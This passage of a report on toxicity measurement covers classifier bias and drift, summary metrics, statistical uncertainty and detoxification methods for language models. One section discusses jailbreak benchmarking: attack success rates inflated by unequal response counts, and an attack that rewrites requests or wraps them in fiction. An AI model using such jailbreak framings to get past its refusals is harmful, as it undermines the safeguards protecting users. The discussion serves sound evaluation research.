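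To fix this, Jigsaw added harmless sentences from Wikipedia that contained the same words, until those words were no more common in toxic comments than other words were. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and measured progress by inserting them into template sentences. This works for the terms on the list, but someone has to choose those terms.

Some combinations of words can also raise the score of a harmless sentence. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* compared two versions of a sentence agreeing with a previous comment. Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 32% when the writer was "a Black woman" and 3% when the writer was "a French man". A test with a cut-off of 50% would count neither version as toxic, but a difference of this size can put a mildly irritable sentence above the cut-off when it mentions one group and below it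 when it mentions another.

Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues scored tweets in African-American English and found 27.9% of them above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. When they used the tweets to prompt the untreated model, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 continuations per group, so there may still be a real difference, but their ratings suggest that at least some of the gap came from the classifier.

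Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, also tend to receive high toxicity scores. This is an error when the writer of an online comment belongs to the group. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model belongs to no such group, so its use of a slur isn't safe by default. They acknowledge that some applications would need a different rule.

People who condemn abuse often have to quote it, and Perspective often misclassifies their comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports an academic test in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of comments that denounced hate speech while quoting or referring to it. The equivalent for a language model would be a continuation that repeats a prompt's insult to reject it.

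### What classifiers miss

In the same test, Perspective recognised just 66% of hate speech that used a slur, which should be among the easier kinds to detect. Contempt expressed in polite words is harder to detect, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, where the hostility depends on background knowledge rather than any particular word. They also cite a study that compared Perspective with human coders' labels of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score was 0.33 even at the best cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Incivility is not quite the same as toxicity, so part of the low score comes from using a toxicity classifier to measure incivility.

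Toxicity scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A multilingual test could therefore make a model seem more toxic in one language than in another when its outputs are equally toxic in both.

People also disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A score that predicts the average rater's judgment will understate how often people in these groups object.

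A classifier's false alarms and misses don't necessarily cancel out, because both can make a treatment look more effective than it is. A treatment that replaced insults with polite contempt would lower the measured toxic rate if the classifier misses that contempt. So would one that stopped a model from mentioning gay people, if the classifier wrongly flags those mentions as toxic.

### Open classifiers and language models as judges

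Reinforcement learning needs many scores, so a classifier that runs on the researcher's own machine is convenient. In *Insights from the Inverse*, for example, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) took their reward from a classifier, as Bou and colleagues did. Many open classifiers of this kind adapt RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than generate it.

s-nlp's *Toxicity Classification Model* was trained on about two million comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw held between 2018 and 2020. On the test set of the first competition it reached an AUC of 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time. Its F1 score was only 0.76. Toxic comments are rare, so a classifier can rank almost every pair correctly and still have many harmless comments among those it flags. If it made equally many errors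 of each kind, about a quarter of the comments it flagged would be harmless and it would miss about a quarter of the toxic ones.

Unitary trained Detoxify, a set of open classifiers, on data from the same competitions. The version described in *unbiased toxic roberta* uses data that also record which groups a comment mentions, so developers can check for the bias against identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues cite a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with eighteen for Perspective.

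These classifiers share Jigsaw's raters and its definition of toxicity, so when Perspective and Detoxify both flag a continuation, that is weaker confirmation than two independent judgements would be. Their test figures also measure how well they reproduce raters' labels on comments, and they may not do as well on model output. The DeepMind study did compare classifiers with human ratings of model output. Its BERT classifier, trained on similar comments, matched those ratings better than Perspective did for most versions, so an open classifier isn't necessarily worse than Perspective.

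A general language model can also be prompted to judge whether a text is toxic. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested nine models on toxic and harmless sentences from ToxiGen. Results for six of them follow.

| Judge | Harmless sentences flagged | Toxic sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (base model) | 53.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B chat | 46.4% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 0% |
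| Llama 3.2-3B Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B Instruct | 1.1% | 0% |

The base version of Llama 3.1-8B flagged more than half of the harmless sentences, while the version trained to follow instructions flagged about one in ninety. Knowing that a study used a language model as judge is therefore of little use without knowing which model. The best results are impressive for small models, and current models are far more capable. But Zhang and colleagues compared the judges with ToxiGen's existing labels rather than new human ratings. ToxiGen has been public since 2022, so the models may have encountered it in training. And when Zhang and colleagues measured their own detoxification method, they used Perspective with a cut-off of 0.5.

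One clear advantage of language models is that they can consider the whole conversation and a written policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models made for safety classification, work this way. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the policy define toxicity, and that researchers rarely track versions of their prompts. Two studies could use the same judge with different instructions and report very different toxicity rates.

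### How Perspective's scores drifted

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not let users choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They report a 49% fall in the number of prompts labelled toxic, though their counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

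Many of the changes were corrections. "Are you developing an IoT product" had scored 0.78 in 2020 and now scored 0.02. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Several of the prompts newly classified as toxic contained swearwords in unusual spellings or compounds, which the older version had missed. The newer classifier was better in these cases, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

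The drift also undid the collection's even split into four bands of 25,000 sentences each. After rescoring, the lowest band held 48,600 sentences and the highest only 5,228.

Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored continuations of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time. Although HELM had been running for only about six months and the texts were unchanged, the toxic rate changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small change could move a model twelve places because many models had nearly the same rate. The least toxic models hardly moved.

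Research on detoxification methods is vulnerable to the same problem, because authors often copy the figures for older methods from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model while it generates text, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when it was published and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months later. A new method can therefore appear almost ten points better than older ones only because it was scored with a more lenient version of the classifier.

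Rescoring only the continuations creates a subtler error. Studies usually report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and the toxic group, based on 2020 labels, includes many prompts that Perspective no longer scores as toxic. These milder prompts lead to milder continuations, which lower the group's average toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose again. They recommend that researchers publish their continuations with the date of scoring and rescore everything before comparing methods.

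### What the closure ends, and what could replace it

That advice will no longer apply to Perspective once the service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with migration.

Researchers who test a new model in 2027 will be unable to score its output on the scale used by earlier papers. They also won't be able to check a published Perspective score by resubmitting the text, or rescore old and new methods together with a single version. Researchers in 2023 already could not reproduce the scores Perspective gave in 2020, but until the closure, those who had kept their continuations could rescore all of them with the current version.

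Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. The archive holds scores and identifiers but not the texts, which users have to retrieve from the original datasets. Developers of a new classifier can use it to see where their scores differ from Perspective's on the same text, but it can't provide Perspective scores for new model continuations.

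For new tests, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated and whose exact version they report. They find no existing classifier that meets their standards for both reproducibility and stating what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but the model behind its default name can change from one month to the next. Researchers can download Detoxify and keep a fixed copy, which prevents unannounced changes, but that copy also keeps its mistakes and gradually falls behind as people invent new insults.

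In the longer term, they want researchers to own and govern the classifiers they depend on, with separate tests for each language and scores that reflect how much people disagree. They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and rating guidelines. Their paper does not test a classifier that meets these requirements, so it is unknown whether one would match human judgments better than Perspective did.

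Human labels avoid many of these problems, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and the work is unpleasant. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters, about 62% said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

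## How scores become a rate, and how precise the rate is

A test can produce tens of thousands of scores, which researchers condense into one or two figures. Those figures depend on the number of continuations sampled, the method for selecting each word and the choice of summary statistic. They also have a margin of error that many papers don't report.

### Three ways to summarise the scores

Suppose a tester samples k continuations for each of n prompts and counts a continuation as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. The three usual measures are

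*toxic rate = toxic continuations ÷ (n × k)*

*toxicity probability = prompts with at least one toxic continuation ÷ n*

*expected maximum toxicity = (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ) ÷ n*

where M₁ is the highest score among the k continuations of the first prompt, M₂ the highest for the second, and so on.

The invented bus prompt had four continuations, which scored 0.02, 0.03, 0.78 and 0.02. Suppose a second prompt's continuations score 0.01, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.02. One of the eight continuations is toxic, so the toxic rate is 12.5%. One of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the two prompts' highest scores, 0.78 and 0.10, which is 0.44.

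Researchers do not use these names consistently. The "toxic rate" in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which this report calls toxicity probability. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the average Detoxify score of 20-token continuations, with no cut-off. A value of 10% on one of these scales does not correspond to a fixed value on another.

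### More samples, higher figures

If each continuation of a prompt has the same chance p of being toxic, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one toxic continuation in k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

As the tester samples more continuations, the toxic rate stays the same on average, but the toxicity probability rises. How fast it rises depends on whether the risk is spread evenly over the prompts. The toxic rate is 2% in both columns below.

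| Continuations per prompt | Every prompt has a 2% risk | One prompt in ten has a 20% risk, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 10.0% |

In the second column, the extra samples mostly add toxic text from prompts that had already produced some. Real prompts seem to lie between these extremes. Surana and colleagues found 4.2% of GPT-2's single continuations toxic, which would imply a toxicity probability of 66% in 25 attempts if all prompts were equally risky. Gehman and colleagues measured 48%. The two studies used different versions of Perspective, so the comparison is rough, but a lower figure would be expected if some prompts were riskier than others.

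Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. When Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 with no prompt, the figure was 0.44 for 25 samples and 0.65 for 100.

Unequal sample sizes can therefore distort a comparison of methods. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability of the methods Gehman and colleagues tested, at 17% on non-toxic prompts, and further training on non-toxic documents came second at 23%. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, and they describe sampling only 10 continuations per prompt with it, compared with 25 for the other methods. If the 17% comes from 10 samples, PPLM's figure for 25 could be as high as 37%, so the order of the two methods is uncertain.

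Research on jailbreaks has the same problem. Its usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that the judge counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack was given 392 responses per request, and the second was given one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, which is not far below the 88% that an earlier study, using a different judge, reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks.

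*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack scored 32 percentage points higher when it could generate up to 25 responses and the story attack only one, but 50 points lower when each could generate at most five. The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one for the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. They recommend giving all attacks the same number of responses.

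Drawing more samples per prompt also makes at least one false alarm from the judge more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never writes anything toxic will have a toxic rate of 1% but a toxicity probability of 22% over 25 samples.

### Temperature, cut-off and length

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1.0, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% keep those probabilities. At 0.1, the probabilities become about 98% and 2%, so repeated continuations of a prompt are often nearly identical.

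Published tests differ in temperature and sample size. Gehman and colleagues took 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. HELM, the Stanford benchmark, takes five continuations at a temperature of 0.9, so its results are not directly comparable with Gehman and colleagues' measures, which are defined over 25. The main experiments in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* use three continuations at a temperature of 0.1.

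The paper's second protocol, 25 continuations at 1.0, also changes how well treatments appear to work. RAD and SASA both adjust token probabilities during generation, RAD with a separate reward model and SASA with the language model's own internal representations. The table gives toxicity probabilities on the challenging prompts, with both methods at a strength setting of 100.

| Model and treatment | 3 continuations, temperature 0.1 | 25 continuations, temperature 1.0 |
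|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 63.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, RAD | 4.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-2 Large, SASA | 62.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untreated | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, RAD | 5.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, SASA | 28.9% | 59.5% |

RAD cuts Qwen3-4B's figure by 82% under the first protocol and by 23% under the second. SASA appears not to help GPT-2 Large at the low temperature but more than halves its figure at the high one. According to the paper, this is because the most likely token at 0.1 is so far ahead that SASA's adjustments rarely change which token comes next. Both protocols are valid, but a claim that a method "reduces toxicity by 82%" is incomplete without the sampling settings.

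A higher temperature can raise the toxicity probability without making the average continuation more toxic. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request from two Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. As an extreme example, suppose a fifth of requests always succeed at a low temperature and the rest never do, while at a high temperature every request succeeds a fifth of the time. Single responses succeed 20% of the time at both temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rises from 20% to nearly 100%.

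A chat model's refusals vary between runs too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Testing each prompt once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category.

Using a cut-off can also make a small change look large. With a cut-off of 0.5, a treatment that lowers every score from 0.55 to 0.45 reduces the toxic rate from 100% to zero, though readers might barely notice the change. TIDE, the method proposed in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5, and then stops. On GPT-2 Large, its toxicity probability was 0.3%, compared with 6.2% for DeStein, a method that steers the model's activations. But DeStein had the lower expected maximum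 toxicity, at 0.116 against 0.156 for TIDE. Reporting both measures makes it easier to tell whether a method has made text much milder or only moved its score just below the cut-off.

Longer continuations are more likely to contain something toxic. If each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 2% chance of containing an insult, a 100-token continuation would contain one almost 10% of the time. The classifier can misjudge very short continuations because they end partway through a word. Welbl and colleagues repeated their automatic tests with longer continuations and removed the unfinished sentence at the end of each. Their overall findings were similar, and Perspective tended to agree more closely with human raters.

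### How large the sampling error is

If a model gives one output for each of 100 prompts and 2 of the outputs are toxic, the estimated toxic rate is 2%. Another 100 prompts of the same kind might well produce no toxic outputs, or five. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook formula is

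*observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)*

For 2 toxic outputs in 100, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no toxic outputs, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. In small tests, the interval also contains the true rate less often than it should. In simulations with 100 items per test, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

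They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which keeps every candidate rate p for which

*|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

The Wilson interval uses the candidate rate in the square root instead of the observed one. If the true rate were 7%, results on 100 prompts would usually fall within about 5 points of it, so an observed 2% is barely compatible with it. The Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 toxic outputs in 100, and 1.3% to 3.0% for the same rate on 1,199 prompts, the size of the challenging subset. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider, and gives 0.2% to 7.0% for 2 in 100.

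The choice of formula matters much less when the rate is not close to zero. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly identifies 264 of 300 cases. The textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. Detoxified models, however, tend to have rates close to zero, where the textbook formula is at its worst.

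If the true rate of toxic outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no toxic outputs in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,199 trials with a rate of up to about 0.25%.

Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, have the same problem. If all 100 outputs are harmless, every resample also contains 100 harmless outputs, so the interval again has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

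All these formulas assume independent trials, but 25 continuations of one prompt are not independent. In the uneven example above, where only one prompt in ten is risky, a test with 100 prompts and 25 continuations of each produces 2,500 scores. Treating those scores as independent gives a margin of error of about ±0.5 points around the 2% toxic rate. The correct margin is about ±1.3 points, because the result depends heavily on how many of the 100 prompts are risky. The 2,500 scores give about the same precision as 460 independent ones, so sampling once from each of 2,500 prompts would be much more precise. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped data also produces intervals that are too narrow in small tests.

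### Differences between training runs

A confidence interval calculated from prompts describes only one trained model. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models whose further training differed only in the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap that adding prompts would not narrow.

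Random choices can also decide which of two methods scores better. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of compressing a model, both of which use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing only the sample reversed the ranking of the methods in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. These tests measured accuracy, but the same problem applies to toxicity. A paper therefore needs to train several models with each method, not just one, before its results can support much of a conclusion about the methods.

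### Relative and absolute reductions

A fall from 2% to 1% is a reduction of 50%, or of one percentage point. Both are correct, but the relative figure sounds more impressive when rates are low. Compared with the best earlier result, Welbl and colleagues' strongest combinations of treatments reduced toxicity probability 6-fold on toxic prompts, from 49% to 8% (41 points), and 17-fold on non-toxic prompts, from 17% to 1% (16 points). The 17-fold figure is also sensitive to rounding, because a published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, which makes the reduction anywhere from 11-fold to 34-fold.

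Relative reductions in toxicity probability also depend on the number of samples. Suppose a treatment lowers the chance that a continuation is toxic from 20% to 10% on every prompt. The toxic rate falls by half, but the toxicity probability over 25 samples falls only from 99.6% to 92.8%, because almost every prompt still produces at least one toxic continuation.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equivalent

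As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study could not detect one. Suppose one method produces 2 toxic outputs in 100 and another produces 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 2 points in favour of the second method to 8 points against it. The test is therefore too small to show whether the methods perform equally well.

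An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two methods differ by a meaningful amount and asks for evidence that they don't. Before seeing the results, the researchers set a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test two hypotheses, that the first method is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the methods are equivalent within that margin. They can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.) In the example, the interval runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the methods fail a test with a margin of 2 points. The data don't show that the methods differ either, so the result is inconclusive.

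Testing both methods on the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The number of prompts needed then depends on d, the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two methods produces toxic text. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero,

*prompts needed ≈ 8.6 × d ÷ margin²*

If the methods disagree on 4% of prompts and the margin is 2 points, the test needs about 860 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement to about 3,400. If the methods disagree on 20% of prompts, even the 2-point margin requires about 4,300, more than three times the size of the challenging subset. Singh's version of the formula uses 6.2 instead of 8.6, which gives only about a 60% chance of success because random error can push the estimate past the margin in either direction. A true difference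 above zero raises the requirement further.

Two methods with the same toxic rate can differ on many individual prompts. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed models scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on nearly 18% of the problems one model was right and the other was wrong. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

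The same standard applies to detoxification. Joselowitz and colleagues say that training with a learned reward gives "comparable or improved performance", but "comparable" can't be tested without a margin. If the only concern is that the learned reward might be worse, one of the two tests is enough.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest. For toxicity, that effect depends on the starting rate. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable when both methods leave about 30% of outputs toxic, but when one leaves 2%, the other could produce toxic outputs nearly twice as often and still pass the test. A margin of half a point would rule that out, but if the methods disagreed on 3% of prompts, the test would need more than 10,000 prompts.

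## What the test finds about detoxification methods

Every family of detoxification methods has lowered measured toxicity on at least some held-out prompts, though by very different amounts. The usual baseline is the set of treatments that Gehman and colleagues tried on GPT-2 in 2020. Given a toxic prompt, the untreated model had an 88% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts.

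The simplest method was a blocklist, which set the probability of every listed swearword and slur to zero. It left the toxicity probability at 81%, presumably because many insults contain no listed word. Another method learned how strongly each token was associated with toxic text and made the less toxic tokens more likely, which left the toxicity probability at 80%. For a third, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents that began with a toxic or non-toxic label, then put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. This left it at 84%. Further training on only non-toxic documents worked much better, leaving it at 59%.

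PPLM had the lowest figure, at 49%. It uses a small classifier that detects toxicity in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Before the model generates each token, PPLM shifts those activations in the direction that most reduces the predicted toxicity. The 49% figure may make PPLM look more effective than it is, because PPLM seems to have had only 10 attempts per prompt instead of 25.

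### Filtering and rewriting the training text

A developer who controls pretraining can remove toxic documents before training starts. Welbl and colleagues did this with C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained a separate model from scratch on each filtered version. The model trained on all of C4 had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 on Perspective left 85% of the collection and lowered the probability to 63%. Limits of 0.1 and 0.05 lowered it to 56% and 41%, but the 0.05 limit left only 22% of the documents.

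The test somewhat favours this treatment because Perspective both filtered the documents and scored the results. Welbl and colleagues chose it as the filter because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation".

Cleaner training text also seems to help less when the prompt is toxic. Only 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. Without a prompt, the unfiltered C4 model's toxicity probability was about half of GPT-2's (16% against 33%), but on toxic prompts the two models were almost equal. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a model can learn from few examples of abuse to continue an abusive sentence in the same tone.

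Instead of deleting toxic documents, a developer can rewrite them. *Detoxification for LLM* proposes a method called HSPD, which works as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives a hateful sentence and an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity but with the same meaning.
2. A smaller model, trained on the hateful sentences, predicts the next token alongside it. Where the smaller model gives a token a higher probability than the main model does, HSPD can make that token less likely. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens it suppresses and the harder it suppresses them.
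3. HSPD generates several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combination of a low Detoxify score and similarity to the original.
4. The developer trains the target model further on the rewrites.

The test used Detoxify to score 25 continuations of each ToxiGen prompt. For GPT2-XL, the toxicity probability fell from 54% to 18% on the kinds of hate that the rewritten sentences covered, such as racism and sexism. On prompts about disability, which the rewritten sentences did not cover, it fell from 40% to 19%. The improvement from 0.42 to 0.18 given in the abstract is relative to the best earlier methods, not the untreated model.

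Most of the effect came from the second step. In a simpler version with one rewrite per sentence, the instruction alone lowered GPT2-XL's figure from 54% to 48%, and adding the smaller model lowered it to 26%. The classifier that helped prepare the training text also scored the result, as with Welbl and colleagues' filter.

The paper presents HSPD as a way to clean a pretraining collection, but its experiments tested further training on the rewrites, using models already pretrained on ordinary web text. They therefore extend the 2020 result for further training on clean documents. They don't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the toxic part of a whole pretraining collection and trained a model on it from scratch.

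### Steering and filtering during generation

Many developers can't or don't want to retrain a model, so a large group of methods changes only how it generates text. One of the simplest is Welbl and colleagues' output filter. It returns the first of up to four continuations that their BERT classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passes.

On toxic prompts, the output filter alone lowered the toxicity probability from 87% to 31%, further than the strictest filtering of the training data did. The two filters together lowered it to 8%, and adding PPLM to both left it at 8%. PPLM alone lowered it only to 76%, a much smaller effect than Gehman and colleagues found with GPT-2.

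Arithmetic helps explain why the two filters work so well together. Suppose a prompt makes the model produce toxic text half the time, and the output filter always detects toxic text. The filter then returns toxic text only when all four draws are toxic, which happens 6.3% of the time. Over 25 returned continuations, the chance of at least one toxic result is still 80%. If cleaner training data halves the chance of a toxic draw to 25%, all four draws are toxic only 0.4% of the time, and the chance over 25 continuations falls to 9%. Without the output filter, the same improvement in the training data would hardly have changed the result, because at least one of the 25 continuations would almost certainly have been toxic either way.

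Other methods change the probability of each token as the model generates it. DExperts does this with two helper models, and GeDi with a small model that estimates whether each possible next token would make the text more toxic. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* reran both on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts, generating three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The toxicity probability fell from 63.9% to 56.2% with DExperts and to 25.0% with GeDi.

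The paper's own method, TIDE, changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. It makes several copies of the embeddings, adds small random changes to each copy, generates a continuation from each and scores the continuations with Perspective. It then uses the scores to estimate which change would lower toxicity most and shifts the embeddings that way. It repeats this until a continuation scores below 0.5, for at most ten rounds. The changes are so small that the altered embeddings still correspond to the original words.

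TIDE lowered the toxicity probability to 0.3% on GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-4B, 0.2% on Gemma 2-2B and 6.0% on Llama 3.1-8B. These results are close to zero partly because the search and the test use the same classifier and cut-off, so the test largely measures how often the search failed.

TIDE reduces toxicity, but some of its lead over RAD, which steers token probabilities with a reward model, comes from having access to the judge, Perspective. The paper rescored the continuations with a second judge, Detoxify, and compared TIDE with RAD at a strength that gave similar fluency. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was well below RAD's under Perspective (0.156 against 0.209) but only slightly below it under Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large lead under both judges.

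TIDE also uses much more computation than ordinary generation. On GPT-2 Large, a search took about three rounds on average, with nine continuations in each, so TIDE generated and scored almost 30 continuations. The paper does not compare TIDE with an output filter that draws 30 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keeps the least toxic. That would be a strong baseline, since Welbl and colleagues' filter worked well with only four draws.

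### Reinforcement learning with a classifier's score

Methods that work during generation need extra computation for every reply. Reinforcement learning moves most of that cost into training.

In the simplest version, a classifier scores the finished continuation and the training algorithm assigns the reward to the last token. If the continuation has three sentences and one is an insult, this reward doesn't indicate which one, so the algorithm has to infer it from many examples.

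Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared this approach with giving a reward after every sentence. They used Perspective as the classifier and defined

*reward for a sentence = toxicity score of the text before it − toxicity score of the text including it*

Suppose the text's toxicity score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.75 after the second and 0.70 after the third. If an empty text scores zero, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.70 and +0.05. The second sentence receives nearly all the penalty, and the third receives a small reward because it makes the whole text slightly less toxic.

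The three rewards add up to −0.70. Their sum is always the negative of the final score, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. A single reward for the whole text, which Wu and colleagues set at one minus the toxicity score, would be 0.30. The two schemes therefore rank finished texts in the same order and differ only in how they divide the credit between sentences. Since the goal is the same, any difference in results comes from how easily the algorithm can learn from each reward.

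Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with either one reward per continuation or one per sentence, and tested it on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with continuations of up to 48 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity over four continuations was 0.192 for the untreated model, 0.130 with continuation rewards and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, but they required more calls to Perspective for each example.

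DExperts scored 0.136 in the same test, so ordinary reinforcement learning was barely better than a method that leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Sentence rewards produced the larger improvement. The results are averages over three training runs, so they are less likely to be due to a lucky run than those in most of these papers. However, Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the test shows that the model learned to write text that Perspective rates as less toxic, but is only indirect evidence that people would find it less toxic.

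### Training on pairs of better and worse text

Preference training needs no classifier score during training. The developer collects pairs of texts that follow the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and trains the model to favour the preferred one. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

*loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the better text) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse text)])*

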